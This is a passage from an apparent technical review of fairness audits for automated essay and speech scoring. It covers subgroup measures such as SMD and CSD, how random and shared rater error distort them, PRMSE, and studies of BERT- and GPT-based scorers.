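German speakers were about 0.80 standard deviations above the average, so the formula predicts −0.17 × 0.80 = −0.14 for the almost perfect scorer. Japanese speakers were about 0.63 below it, so the prediction is +0.11. For the random scorer, r is zero and the predictions are −0.80 and +0.63, close to the −0.78 and +0.63 that Loukina and colleagues found.

Under the formula, a group can break the 0.10 limit even if the program takes no account of group membership. At a correlation of 0.71, which is respectable for a real speech scorer, this happens to any group whose average lies more than about a third of a standard deviation from the overall average.

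Loukina and colleagues then confirmed that the score distributions were responsible. They drew 2,700 answers from the test set, 450 per language, with the same mix of human scores for every language. In this sample, the SMDs of the random, perfect and almost perfect scorers were all below 0.02 in absolute value, while the metadata scorer's stayed high. Errors at the ends of the scale affect all groups equally when the groups have the same mix of scores. However, about 80% of the sampled answers had a human score of 3 and only 5% had a 4, so the sample provides little evidence about how a program scores the strongest speakers.

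The random scorer also passes the conditional test, for a different reason. The CSD compares people who have the same human score. The random scorer gives German and Japanese speakers with a human score of 4 the same average, roughly the average for everybody, so its scores are equally inaccurate for both groups. Loukina and colleagues point out that such a scorer harms very proficient speakers and helps weak ones, so it favours some groups if proficiency differs between groups. A low CSD is therefore reassuring only if the program is also accurate.

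They left out one other definition of fairness, that a given automated score should mean the same thing for every group. The random scorer would fail this test badly. Among speakers to whom it gave a 3, the Germans would have an average human score of about 3.35 and the Japanese about 2.29. An admissions officer who trusted those 3s would turn away many stronger German applicants in favour of weaker Japanese ones.

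### Is a blind scorer's gap unfair?

If a testing company replaced its raters with the almost perfect scorer, German speakers' average would fall from 3.35 to 3.16. That is a real loss, and German speakers would appear to have gotten worse to a university comparing this year's applicants with last year's. On this view, the SMD should flag the difference, whatever its cause.

The opposing view is that no German speaker is worse off than a Japanese speaker of equal ability. Everyone who deserves a 4 loses the same amount on average, and German speakers lose more as a group because more of them deserve a 4. The gap therefore isn't evidence that the program responds to anything about German speakers.

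Both views are factually correct, but they suit different decisions. The SMD helps predict how groups' reported scores will change when a program replaces raters. The conditional comparison is the better guide to whether the program treats equally good answers equally, and it also points to a different repair. Loukina and colleagues say it would be counterproductive to search for oddities in how the almost perfect scorer handles German speakers' answers, because the developers would need to make it more accurate overall, especially at the ends of the scale.

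So even with perfect raters, the presence or absence of a gap between automated and human scores in one group does not show whether that group was treated unfairly, contrary to premise 2. Loukina and colleagues found that a program can satisfy OSA, OSD and CSD together if it predicts human scores perfectly or if every group has the same distribution of human scores. Neither is likely in practice, so an auditor has to decide which kind of fairness matters most for the use of the test. They suggest that equal accuracy may be enough if many countries use a system separately and nobody compares scores between them, but they consider a system that fails the conditional test unacceptable for a high-stakes international test.

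### A real speech engine

The researchers next applied the measures to an actual speech-scoring engine. It used speech recognition to extract 77 features of pronunciation, fluency, grammar and vocabulary, and didn't assess the content of the responses. They compared three versions of the engine. The base version used all the features. The second used a separate model trained for each native language. The third used only 34 features, dropping the 43 that varied most with native language among speakers with the same human score.

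| Version | Correlation with human scores | SMD, German speakers | SMD, Japanese speakers | OSD | CSD | CSD, equalised sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.71 | +0.08 | −0.26 | 0.017 | 0.062 | 0.112 |
| Separate model for each language | 0.72 | +0.35 | −0.24 | none | 0.135 | 0.223 |
| Reduced features | 0.67 | −0.07 | −0.18 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.055 |

German speakers would meet the 0.10 limit under the base version, with an SMD of +0.08. But the formula for a blind scorer predicts about −0.23 for them at this correlation, and about +0.18 for Japanese speakers. The engine's SMDs are therefore about 0.3 higher than predicted for German speakers and more than 0.4 lower for Japanese speakers. The conditional estimates point the same way, with German speakers getting 0.16 points more than Spanish speakers with the same human score, and Japanese speakers 0.33 less. In the equalised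 sample the figures were +0.20 and −0.31. German speakers' many top scores had lowered their SMD, which hid the engine's tendency to score them relatively high.

Training a separate model for each native language centred the predictions on each group's own average, and native language no longer had a significant effect on the OSD. But it more than doubled the CSD, since the same performance could now earn different scores depending on the speaker's first language. Dropping the features that varied by language halved the CSD, but it raised the OSD and slightly reduced accuracy.

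All of these results depend on the human scores. A single rater scored most of the answers, and a second rater scored about 6% of them. The correlation between two raters was 0.66 in the test set, slightly lower than the base engine's correlation with the raters, so the human scores contained considerable random error. Supervisors monitored the raters with pre-scored answers and random back-scoring, and no rater scored more than one answer from the same person. Loukina and colleagues acknowledged that the human scores might still contain bias that the engine would learn, but they set that possibility aside "for the sake of simplicity" and treated the scores as a gold standard. This matters little for the simulated scorers, which were meant to show how the measures behave, but it matters a good deal for the real engine, because rater bias could partly explain the −0.33 for Japanese speakers.

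### What earlier audits found

Comparisons of this kind predate the current vocabulary of algorithmic fairness. In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) compared e-rater's scores with those of ETS's raters on the GRE and the TOEFL, by gender, ethnicity and country. The scores were very similar for most groups, with some notable exceptions. Essays from mainland China, for instance, scored higher with e-rater than with the raters. Describing e-rater as lenient toward these essays assumes that the raters' scores were correct.

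Litman, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage*, used three definitions of fairness to compare three types of automated scorer: one with hand-built features, one neural and one hybrid. The scorers rated how well upper elementary pupils used evidence from a text. Their biases across gender, race and socioeconomic status differed by type, so finding no bias in one type is little evidence that another is unbiased.

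Andersen and colleagues (2025) found the score-distribution effect in short answers. They studied 38,722 answers that students in Germany wrote for PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' skills. Students who mainly spoke a foreign language at home got higher machine scores than their human codes warranted. The scoring program was worse at recognising wrong answers than right ones, and these students gave more wrong answers, so they benefited more often from its mistakes.

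Suppose, for example, that a program accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. A group that gets 60% of its answers right gains 6 percentage points from the first error and loses 3 from the second, so its score rises by 3 points. A group that gets 40% right gains 9 and loses 2, so its score rises by 7. The program narrows the gap between the groups by 4 points without any information about language. As with the German speakers, it is disputable whether this is an advantage for the weaker group or simply inaccuracy, although here the lower-scoring group benefits.

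The human codes in PISA come from trained coders. For each item, they must agree with each other on at least 85% of the answers that several of them code, a requirement that checks only their consistency.

Schaller, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Automated Essay Scoring*, used 4,589 argumentative texts by German secondary-school students to compare a simple statistical classifier, a fine-tuned BERT model (BERT is an older and smaller type of language model) and GPT-4. Each model had to identify whether a text contained elements such as an introduction, a main claim or a warrant (a sentence explaining why the evidence supports the claim). The researchers calculated the OSA, OSD and CSD for grade, gender, school type, home language and cognitive ability, and concluded that none of the models trained on the full data was unfair to any subgroup.

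The first of two reasons to discount this verdict is the limit that Schaller and colleagues used. They counted values above 0.1 as a sign of unfairness and credited that limit to Williamson and colleagues, whose 0.10 applies to the SMD, but they applied it to R². With two groups of equal size, an OSD of 0.1 means that the groups' average errors differ by about 0.63 standard deviations of the error, which is a large difference. The base version of the speech engine would have passed easily, with an OSD of 0.017 and a CSD of 0.062, despite an SMD of −0.26 for Japanese speakers. Most of the values that Schaller and colleagues report are so close to zero that a stricter limit would have flagged few more of them, but 0.1 is a poor limit for other studies to use.

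The second reason is accuracy. GPT-4's agreement with the human annotators on warrants was 0.00, no better than chance. As the random scorer showed, a program can do well on the CSD if its scores are equally inaccurate for everyone.

When Schaller and colleagues trained models only on students from the top or bottom quarter of cognitive ability, the models became much less accurate for students outside that quarter. A developer who trains a program on volunteers from academically selective schools might cause the same problem without noticing.

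### Audits of language-model scorers

Several recent audits use the same human scores, which come from PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays on 15 topics by American students in grades 6 to 12. It records each writer's gender, race, economic status, disability status and whether they are still learning English. Raters trained on a rubric from the SAT, the American college admissions test, scored each essay from 1 to 6. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, took those scores as the ground truth for nine scoring methods, including two based on BERT. Models trained on essays about the same topic were more accurate than models trained on essays about other topics, but they were also more often biased by students' economic status.

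Ormerod (2025), in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, trained a newer relative of BERT on the same collection. Its quadratic weighted kappa with the human scores was 0.86, compared with 0.745 between human raters, and its overall SMD was −0.02. The SMDs for some groups were much further from zero. For the version trained on the plain text of the essays, they were −0.59 for English learners, −0.51 for students with disabilities, −0.36 for economically disadvantaged students and +0.44 for Asian and Pacific Islander students. Ormerod called the results higher than expected and recommended measures to reduce bias.

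These SMDs look more like ordinary gaps between groups' average scores than gaps between the model and the raters. Economically disadvantaged students wrote 4,252 of the 10,402 test essays, and an SMD of −0.36 would require the model to mark more than a third of them down by a point. That is hard to reconcile with a model that gave exactly the human score to 67% of all essays. Imprecision alone would instead raise the average of a low-scoring group. If the SMDs do measure gaps between the model and the raters, they show a serious bias. Ormerod also warns that SMDs are unreliable for small groups. The test set had 73 essays by American Indian and Alaskan Native students, and at this level of agreement chance alone could move their SMD by about 0.12 in either direction, more than the 0.10 allowance. Ormerod reports how well the human raters agreed, but did not test their scores for bias.

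Plasencia-Calaña (2025), in *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring*, compared GPT-4o-mini, which marked from the rubric, with models trained on PERSUADE scores. The fairness measure was equalised odds, which comes from machine learning and resembles the CSD. For each score level, it compares groups on how often the program gives that score to essays that deserve it and to essays that don't. A value of 0 means no difference. The differences between boys and girls were small on most topics, but on one, about seeking several people's opinions, the difference for essays with a score of 4 was 0.58 for the best trained model and 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini. For English learners on the same topic, the trained model's difference reached 0.75.

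GPT-4o-mini seems fairer here, but its kappa with the human scores on this topic was only 0.25 with a plain prompt, and a conditional measure is easier to satisfy when scores are inaccurate. The trained model's kappa was not high either, at 0.39.

Plasencia-Calaña partly checked the human scores by trying to predict them from the students' demographic details alone. The predictions were poor on most topics, with a kappa of 0.003 on phones and driving, but kappa reached 0.81 on the topic about seeking opinions. Plasencia-Calaña took this as a sign of very high bias in the scores. It could also reflect real differences in skill, since a predictor of this kind cannot separate the two. The 0.81 is also higher than the agreement between two people who had read the essays, which suggests that something may have been odd about how that topic's essays were collected. The rest of the audit treated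 the human scores as correct. Yang and colleagues, Ormerod and Plasencia-Calaña all relied on the same raters' scores, so an error in those scores would affect all three sets of results, and they can't count as independent findings about bias.

The French study did more to check its reference levels. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* used 27,683 essays from a French proficiency test. Two raters scored each essay independently, and a third rating was added if they differed by more than one level. The researchers derived the reference level from these ratings and the candidate's overall result. They dropped essays for which the two raters disagreed and neither matched the candidate's overall level, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

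They then tested their models on a second set of 961 essays, each scored by between 9 and 55 raters, and found no bias by language, gender or task. The only hints of bias were in 791 essays from the main set on which the two raters had differed by two levels. The largest effects of home language in those essays were an R² of 0.20 for the OSA, 0.15 for the OSD and 0.11 for the CSD, each for a different model or measure. Effects of task appeared in only one of the ten training runs. A panel of 9 or more raters estimates the human true score much better than a pair does, so the result on the second set is stronger evidence than most audits provide, though it does not rule out a bias shared by the whole pool of raters.

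The researchers also read some of the essays that the models had scored badly. One candidate misspelled many words, writing "mont sanc" for "mon sac" (my bag). Another regularly typed "è" for "e", perhaps because of an unfamiliar keyboard or an eye condition that nobody had recorded at registration. A native speaker could easily understand the second text, but the model could not process it properly. A comparison of groups would miss these problems, because an audit can compare only recorded groups and neither candidate would have belonged to one.

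*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) grouped answers by quality instead of by writer. The test set was 304 answers from 152 Israeli high-school students to two biology questions, one on smoking and one on anaemia. An expert marked each answer on ten yes-or-no criteria, and the researchers counted how many of the ten a second marker judged differently.

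| Marker | Criteria judged differently, smoking | Criteria judged differently, anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| BERT model trained on 669 students' answers | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o with ten examples | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.2 with ten examples | 1.66 | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with ten examples | 0.91 | 3.86 |

The GPT models did well on answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong, but on answers that met four to seven of the criteria, they typically differed from the expert on more than two. The trained BERT model had a milder version of the same weakness, with an average difference that never exceeded 1.5 criteria. The second expert did not show this pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the general-purpose models on one question and by far the worst on the other, so even a good audit on a single question can mislead.

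The study didn't compare demographic groups, but its results imply that scoring accuracy could differ between them. If half of one group's answers are partly right and only a quarter of another's are, the same program will mis-score more of the first group's answers. OSA will then be worse for that group even if the program scores equal answers the same way for both groups. The researchers see a fairness problem even without comparing groups, because students who half understand a topic often gain the most from accurate feedback.

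The second expert marked every answer in the test set, which is an unusually careful check on the reference. In an earlier round, the two experts' kappas on 130 answers ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 across the ten criteria. But the second expert had gone over the rubric with the first before marking the test set, which makes the two more likely to agree and also more likely to share a mistaken reading of a partly right answer.

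## Random error in human scores and its effect on an audit

The two biology experts in the Israeli study agreed almost perfectly, but most audits use reference scores on which raters agree much less. Premise 3 of the audit argument is that random error in these scores is small or that the auditor has corrected for it. On many tests the error is large, and the usual fairness measures don't correct for it. The error makes a program look less accurate than it is, and it can make a program that treats two groups identically look biased against one of them.

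### Estimating the error by scoring essays twice

Classical test theory, the standard statistical model of test scores, splits each human score into two parts:

H = T + e

T is the human true score, and e is the random error in one rater's score. The model assumes that the errors average zero, are equally large for all essays, and have nothing to do with T or with another rater's error on the same essay. The variance of the human scores (the square of their standard deviation) is then the sum of two variances:

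Var(H) = Var(T) + Var(e)

Reliability is the share that comes from true scores, Var(T) ÷ Var(H).

Nobody can observe T, but an auditor can estimate both variances if two randomly chosen raters have both scored some of the essays. T is the same for both raters, so the difference between their scores is the difference between their errors, and the average squared difference is twice the error variance. In this invented example, two raters score the same 100 essays from 1 to 3. Each cell gives the number of essays.

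| | Second rater gives 1 | Second rater gives 2 | Second rater gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater gives 1 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| First rater gives 2 | 8 | 24 | 8 |
| First rater gives 3 | 2 | 8 | 20 |

The raters agree on 64 essays, differ by one point on 32 and by two points on 4. The average squared difference is (32 × 1 + 4 × 4) ÷ 100 = 0.48, and the error variance is half of that, 0.24. Each rater's scores have a variance of 0.60, which leaves 0.36 for the true scores. Reliability is therefore 0.36 ÷ 0.60 = 0.60, which is also the correlation between the two raters.

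Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. If each rater still gave 30 ones, 40 twos and 30 threes but assigned them at random, the average squared difference would be 1.20. The actual average is 0.48, so QWK is 1 − 0.48 ÷ 1.20 = 0.60. Because the differences are squared, one two-point disagreement lowers QWK as much as four one-point disagreements. QWK equals the correlation here because the two raters' scores have the same average and the same spread. If one rater were stricter, QWK would be lower than the correlation.

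Agreement between raters varies a lot from test to test. *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) cites correlations between raters of 0.63 to 0.85 across the questions in ASAP, a public set of student essays that researchers often use to compare scoring programs. In the test of spoken English from the previous section, the correlation was 0.66, so about a third of the variation in single scores was random error. Short answers are often easier to score consistently. *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement* (Johnson and McCaffrey, 2023) analyses three reading questions for middle-school students, on which the correlations between raters were 0.88 to 0.91.

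ETS sets no minimum reliability for human scores, but it considers a reliability of about 0.30 or less a sign that raters may not be able to use the rubric properly. It has also found that when QWK between raters is below 0.60, the programs it trains on their scores are nearly always too inaccurate to use.

### Why a perfect program would seem to make mistakes

A program's correlation with human scores depends on the raters as well as on the program. The program's mistakes have nothing to do with the momentary lapses of whichever rater happened to get the essay. Random error therefore widens the spread of the human scores without adding anything that the program could predict. If H₁ and H₂ are two raters' scores for the same essays,

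cor(M, H) = cor(M, T) × √cor(H₁, H₂)

The square root of the speaking test's 0.66 is 0.81, so a program that gave every speaker exactly the true score would correlate at only 0.81 with one rater's scores. The real speech engine correlated at 0.71 with the raters, so it would correlate at about 0.87 with the true scores.

The usual minimum of 0.70 for a program's agreement with raters is stricter on tests where the raters agree less with each other. If the raters correlate at 0.70 with each other, a program that correlates at 0.85 with the true scores will correlate at 0.71 with the raters and pass. If the raters correlate at only 0.66, the same program will correlate at 0.69 with them and fail.

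Loukina and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation, so they knew the true scores. They generated true scores for 10,000 simulated answers on a scale from 1 to 6, then created 200 raters by adding random error to those scores. The raters came in four groups of 50, with average correlations between raters of 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80. The researchers also created 25 scoring programs, from very poor to almost perfect.

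They then took one good program, from a group whose scores correlated at about 0.91 with the true scores, and compared its scores with the average of two raters' scores. The program's scores were the same in every comparison, but their correlation with the raters' average was 0.69 on average when the raters came from the least consistent group and 0.86 when they came from the most consistent group.

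The formula gives the same results. Averaging two raters' scores raises reliability from r to 2r ÷ (1 + r), which is 0.57 for the least consistent raters and 0.89 for the most consistent. Multiplying 0.91 by the square roots of these reliabilities gives 0.69 and 0.86.

Evaluators often try to allow for poor human scores by comparing the program's agreement with the raters to the raters' agreement with each other. This didn't work in the simulation. The good program's correlation was 0.05 to 0.30 higher than the raters' own, and the gap was largest when the raters were worst. When Loukina and colleagues tested each program against a different pair of raters, as happens when separate studies use separate data, this comparison ranked some almost perfect programs below some middling ones.

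### Agreeing with raters better than they agree with each other

Developers sometimes report that a program agrees with human raters better than the raters agree with one another. That is less impressive than it sounds, because they usually compare the program with the average of two raters, and an average contains less random error than either score. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives two better yardsticks for QWK, which anyone can calculate for a set of essays with two scores each. The theoretical ceiling is the QWK of a program that predicts every true score perfectly. The human-like ceiling is the QWK of a program whose errors are as large as a single rater's. If ρ₁ is the reliability of one rater's scores and ρ₂ that of the average of two,

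theoretical ceiling ≈ √ρ₂

human-like ceiling ≈ √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

Uto calculated both for the eight ASAP questions and for ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners with separate scores for six aspects of writing, such as grammar and vocabulary. These are the averages:

| QWK | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Between two raters | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Human-like ceiling | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Theoretical ceiling | 0.93 | 0.82 |
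| BERT model, against the raters' combined score | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Stronger published model, against the raters' combined score | 0.82 | 0.69 |

On ELLIPSE, the BERT model agreed with the raters better than they agreed with each other, but it was less accurate than one rater. The stronger models were more accurate than a single rater on average, but this comparison is approximate because their developers set up the data slightly differently. Both were well below the theoretical ceiling.

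LaFlair et al. report that the Duolingo English Test's first automatic marker of writing had a kappa of 0.82 with the average human grade, compared with 0.79 between the graders. By the same arithmetic, if 0.79 is roughly the reliability of one grader, another grader of the same quality would have had a kappa of about 0.84 with that average, slightly higher than the automatic marker's.

### Measuring accuracy against the true score

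Many raters per essay would make the human scores nearly free of random error, but in the simulation it took at least ten extra ratings per answer to get stable results. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) removes the error by calculation instead. Since H = T + e, the gap between the program and the rater is

M − H = (M − T) − e

Squaring this and averaging over all essays gives

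average (M − H)² = average (M − T)² + Var(e)

because e has nothing to do with M or T, so the cross term averages zero. An auditor can calculate the left side directly, estimate Var(e) from the double-scored essays, and subtract it to get the program's mean squared error against the true scores. PRMSE compares this with the error from giving every essay the overall average, which is Var(T):

PRMSE = 1 − average (M − T)² ÷ Var(T)

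The raters in the table above had an error variance of 0.24 and a true-score variance of 0.36. If a program's average squared difference from one rater's scores is 0.33, subtracting 0.24 leaves 0.09, and PRMSE is 1 − 0.09 ÷ 0.36 = 0.75. Without the correction, it would be 1 − 0.33 ÷ 0.60 = 0.45. In Loukina and colleagues' simulation, the uncorrected figure for the good program ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on the raters, while PRMSE ranged only from 0.76 to 0.82, close to the known value of 0.80. Ranking by PRMSE also put programs tested against different raters in the right order.

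The correction can reverse a comparison between two programs. If a program's scores are on the most favourable scale, PRMSE is cor(M, H)² ÷ cor(H₁, H₂). On the third of Johnson and McCaffrey's reading questions, the program correlated at 0.74 with raters who correlated at 0.88 with each other, and its PRMSE was 0.62. The speech engine correlated at 0.71 with its raters, who correlated at 0.66 with each other, so its PRMSE would be about 0.76. The speech engine is closer to the true scores even though it agrees less with its raters.

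### How high PRMSE needs to be

In a 2023 study, Casabianca and colleagues asked how far PRMSE could fall before test takers' results changed. They used data from 11,532 test takers on an English test for school pupils, with six written tasks and 26 multiple-choice reading questions. The automated scores for one task, describing a picture, had a PRMSE of 0.986. The researchers made these scores less accurate by adding noise, shifting their average or changing their spread, then recalculated everyone's overall result for the full test and for a shorter version with three written tasks and 13 reading questions.

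On the short test, the original automated scores placed 98.8% of pupils at the same performance level, out of four, as human scoring did. With enough noise to bring PRMSE down to 0.46, agreement fell to 90.0% on the short test but was still 96.8% on the full test. Shifting the average score and changing the spread of scores produced almost the same PRMSE (0.66 and 0.68), but the shift moved about 8% of pupils on the short test to a different level, while the change in spread moved about 1%.

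Casabianca and colleagues suggest that automated scores with a PRMSE above about 0.95 can largely stand in for human ones. Below 0.70, they would avoid using the scores without other evidence. In between, the decision depends on how much the task counts towards the result and what is at stake. They also advise caution below 0.95 on fairness grounds, because the lower the PRMSE, the more the automated scores can vary for reasons that human scores don't reflect, and those reasons may be related to test takers' group membership.

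PRMSE does not measure fairness, though, and it changes little when a program's average score shifts, which is the kind of error that worries auditors most. A shift measured in standard deviations of the true scores lowers PRMSE by its square, so a shift of 0.10 lowers it by only 0.01. In the picture task, a shift of 0.37 standard deviations lowered PRMSE only from 0.986 to 0.847. A program could be that much too harsh on one group and still look accurate, so auditors also need to check group averages.

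Casabianca and colleagues also mention, without explanation, an item with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, both well within the customary limits, but a PRMSE of just 0.25. Under the classical model, a program with a PRMSE of 0.25 can't have a QWK above about 0.83, even against raters who make no errors, so these figures can't all be correct for the same scores. The conflict could come from a poor estimate of the error variance, or from rounding, since evaluators often round automated scores before calculating QWK but not before calculating PRMSE. An auditor who looked only at the customary statistics would have had no reason to investigate further.

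Estimates of PRMSE can be poor because they depend entirely on the double-scored essays. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, though 500 may be enough if raters correlate above 0.65. The quality of the estimate depends on the number of double-scored essays, not the percentage. In their simulation, PRMSE values from samples of 100 spanned a range of 0.12 with the most consistent raters and 1.01 with the least consistent. Some were as high as 1.6, although a true PRMSE can't exceed 1.

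### Groups whose essays are harder to score

Random error can also change a fairness verdict. Suppose a program is equally accurate for groups A and B, but raters are less consistent on group B's essays:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Program's mean squared error against true scores | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Error variance of the human scores | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Program's mean squared error against human scores | 0.40 | 0.55 |

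The auditor sees only the last row, and the overall score accuracy (OSA) measure, which compares squared errors across groups, would count against the program. The auditor can also miss a real difference. If the program's own error were 0.35 for group A and 0.20 for group B, both groups would show 0.55, and the auditor would conclude that the program was equally accurate for both.

Raters could well be less consistent on some groups' essays. In Palermo's study, for example, they scored younger children's answers slightly less accurately. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* ask testing programmes to investigate when there is credible evidence that measurement error differs substantially between groups. But *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) notes that studies of automated scoring by group have mostly compared average scores, not precision.

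The remedy is to estimate each group's error variance separately and subtract it, but small groups may not have enough double-scored essays for a precise estimate. If a test double-scores 10% of its essays, a group of 500 people who write one essay each has only about 50. With that many in each group, the estimates of 0.20 and 0.35 would typically be off by about 0.04 and 0.07. It would then be hard to tell whether rater error explains the 0.15 difference between the groups.

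Correlations and QWK can mislead even if raters are equally consistent on both groups' essays. Suppose the error variance is 0.20 for both groups, but the variance of true scores is 0.60 in group A and 0.30 in group B. Reliability is then 0.75 in group A and 0.60 in group B. A program that predicted every true score perfectly would correlate with the raters' scores at 0.87 in group A and 0.77 in group B. An auditor might think the program worked less well for group B, when group B's essays were just more alike in quality.

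### Essays with the same human score

The conditional score difference (CSD) compares people from different groups who received the same human score. Two essays with the same human score can have different true scores, so the CSD may not compare like with like.

Suppose group A's average is 3.5 and group B's is 3.0, and the reliability within each group is 0.66. Consider the essays that got a 4. Some deserved less from this pool of raters and were lucky, and others deserved more and were unlucky. Group B has fewer essays with a true score near 4, so more of its 4s are lucky ones. Under the classical model, if true scores and errors are roughly normally distributed, the average true score of essays with a given human score is

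group average + reliability × (human score − group average)

For group A's 4s, this is 3.5 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 3.83. For group B's, it is 3.0 + 0.66 × 1.0 = 3.66. A program that gave every essay exactly its true score would therefore give group B's 4s 0.17 points less than group A's, and the audit would report a bias against group B. The average human score cancels out, so the false gap is the same at every score:

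false gap = (1 − reliability) × difference between group averages

Here the false gap is 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.17. Collecting more essays doesn't shrink it but makes it more likely to be statistically significant. It always makes the program look too harsh on the group with the lower average, so a program that really was 0.17 points too generous to group B would show no gap and pass the audit.

The simulations in the 2019 study by Loukina, Madnani and Zechner couldn't reveal this problem because their "perfect" scorer was the human score plus a little noise. It reproduced the raters' random errors, so it passed the conditional test. A scorer that gave everyone their true score, without those errors, would have failed.

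The problem affects the results for the real speech engine. Among speakers with the same human score, the engine gave German speakers 0.49 points more than Japanese speakers, whose average human score was 1.06 points lower. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.66, even an error-free engine would show a false gap of about 0.34 × 1.06 = 0.36. This figure is rough because the reliability within each language group is probably lower than 0.66, which would make the false gap larger, while the engine's own inaccuracy would make it smaller. The sample in which every language had the same mix of human scores has the same problem, since it also matches speakers on their observed scores.

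Random error also changes what to expect from the SMD. The formula in the previous section, −(1 − r) × d, gave a language-blind engine an SMD of about −0.23 for German speakers and +0.18 for Japanese speakers. It assumed that the engine's errors had nothing to do with language among speakers with the same human score. Johnson and McCaffrey work out the gap in z-scores for a program that treats people with the same true score alike. In terms of observable correlations, their result is

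SMD(g) ≈ [cor(M, H) ÷ cor(H₁, H₂) − 1] × d

where d is again the group's distance from the overall average human score in standard deviations. If the program agrees with the raters exactly as well as they agree with each other, the gap is zero for every group. For the speech engine, the bracket is 0.71 ÷ 0.66 − 1, or about 0.08. The expected SMD is then +0.06 for German speakers and −0.05 for Japanese speakers, and the engine's actual values were +0.08 and −0.26. The apparent advantage for German speakers almost disappears. Japanese speakers still score about 0.2 standard deviations lower than expected, which random error doesn't explain.

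### Comparing essays with the same true score

According to ETS's guidance, it may be better to treat responses as equivalent when their human true scores are equal, rather than their ratings. Nobody knows which responses have equal true scores, so an auditor needs a statistical method to compare them.

Johnson and McCaffrey propose errors-in-variables regression. Like the CSD calculation, it predicts the automated score from the human score and the group, but it first subtracts the estimated error variance from the variance of the human scores. In the example with groups A and B, the group averages differ by 0.5 points in both the error-free program's scores and the raters' scores. Random error flattens the relationship between human and automated scores, so in an ordinary regression the predicted automated score rises by only 0.66 points for each extra human point. The human scores therefore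 account for 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.33 of the difference, and the regression attributes the remaining 0.17 to the group. The corrected regression has a slope of 1, so the human scores account for the full 0.5 and the estimated group effect is zero.

Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022), in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*, correct for the error by having the auditor match people on a weighted sum of their human and automated scores. The less error a score contains, the more weight it gets. Among essays with the same sum, the true score has no further effect on the automated score, so if one group still gets higher automated scores than another, the program is treating them differently.

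In the simplest case, the program uses the same scale as the raters and its random errors are as large as one rater's. The weights are then equal, so the auditor can match essays on the average of the two scores. If the program is fair, its score on essays that average 4 will be above the rater's about as often as below it in both groups. Matching on the human score alone lacks this balance because it selects for the rater's random errors but not the program's.

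Johnson and McCaffrey tried their methods on the three reading questions. Raters had double-scored about 5% of the more than 16,000 answers to each question, and they compared seven racial and ethnic groups. On the first two questions, which had three-point scales, the largest differences between any two groups after correction were about 0.05 and 0.06 points. On the third, with a four-point scale, Asian students gained 0.22 points relative to American Indian and Alaska Native students with the same true score.

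The program based its scores on which pairs of letters occurred in an answer. Four of the five pairs that most favoured Asian students came from words in the question, such as "persuasive" and "sides", which Asian students were more likely to repeat. Asian students also used a wider range of pairs, 127 on average compared with 82, and this alone added about 0.07 points to their scores. So correcting for random error can clear some programs but reveal real differences in others and help developers trace them.

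### The raters' shared bias stays in

The correction removes only the error that differs from one rater to another. It gives an estimate of T, the score this pool of raters would agree on, not D, the score the essay deserves. Johnson and McCaffrey assume that the human scores are fair and say that auditors must check this before using their methods.

The formulas can't detect a bias that all the raters share. Suppose every rater takes 0.3 points off each of group B's essays for no good reason. The raters still differ from one another by the same amounts, so the estimated error variance doesn't change. The deduction becomes part of group B's true scores, as the formulas define them. A program that gave both groups the scores they deserved would then appear to be 0.3 points too generous to group B, even after a flawless correction for random error.

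Uto also warns that biases shared by raters can make the estimated ceilings too high. PRMSE has the same weakness. In the example with three score levels, the variance of the true scores was 0.36. Suppose 0.10 of that comes from a feature, such as length, that all the raters reward but the test isn't meant to measure. Suppose also that this feature is unrelated to the quality of the essays. A program that gave every essay the score it deserved would have a PRMSE of 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.36 = 0.72, just above the minimum of 0.70. A program that also rewarded length exactly as the raters do would have a PRMSE of 1.

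## Evidence that human raters score groups differently

Correcting for random error does not remove harshness that all the raters share, so premise 4, that human error does not depend on group, needs separate evidence. Much of the research concerns classroom teachers, who usually know whose work they are marking. Less of it concerns trained test raters, who see no names but can still hear an accent or notice a dialect.

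### Which rater errors can distort a comparison

*Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) introduces a journal issue on statistical models of human ratings and describes four well-documented patterns: severity, central tendency, halo and differential rater functioning.

Some raters are consistently too severe or too lenient. Eckes describes this as the most pervasive and damaging rater effect. In an earlier article, Eckes cites studies in which differences in severity persisted after training, and one in which they lasted three years. These differences bias a comparison between groups only if stricter raters score a larger share of one group's essays than of the other's. Suppose some raters are 0.2 points stricter than the rest. If they score half of each group's essays, both groups lose 0.1 points on average and the comparison is unaffected. If they score half of group A's essays but 80% of group B's,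 group B loses an extra 0.06 points. This could happen if a testing company gives all of one state's essays to one team.

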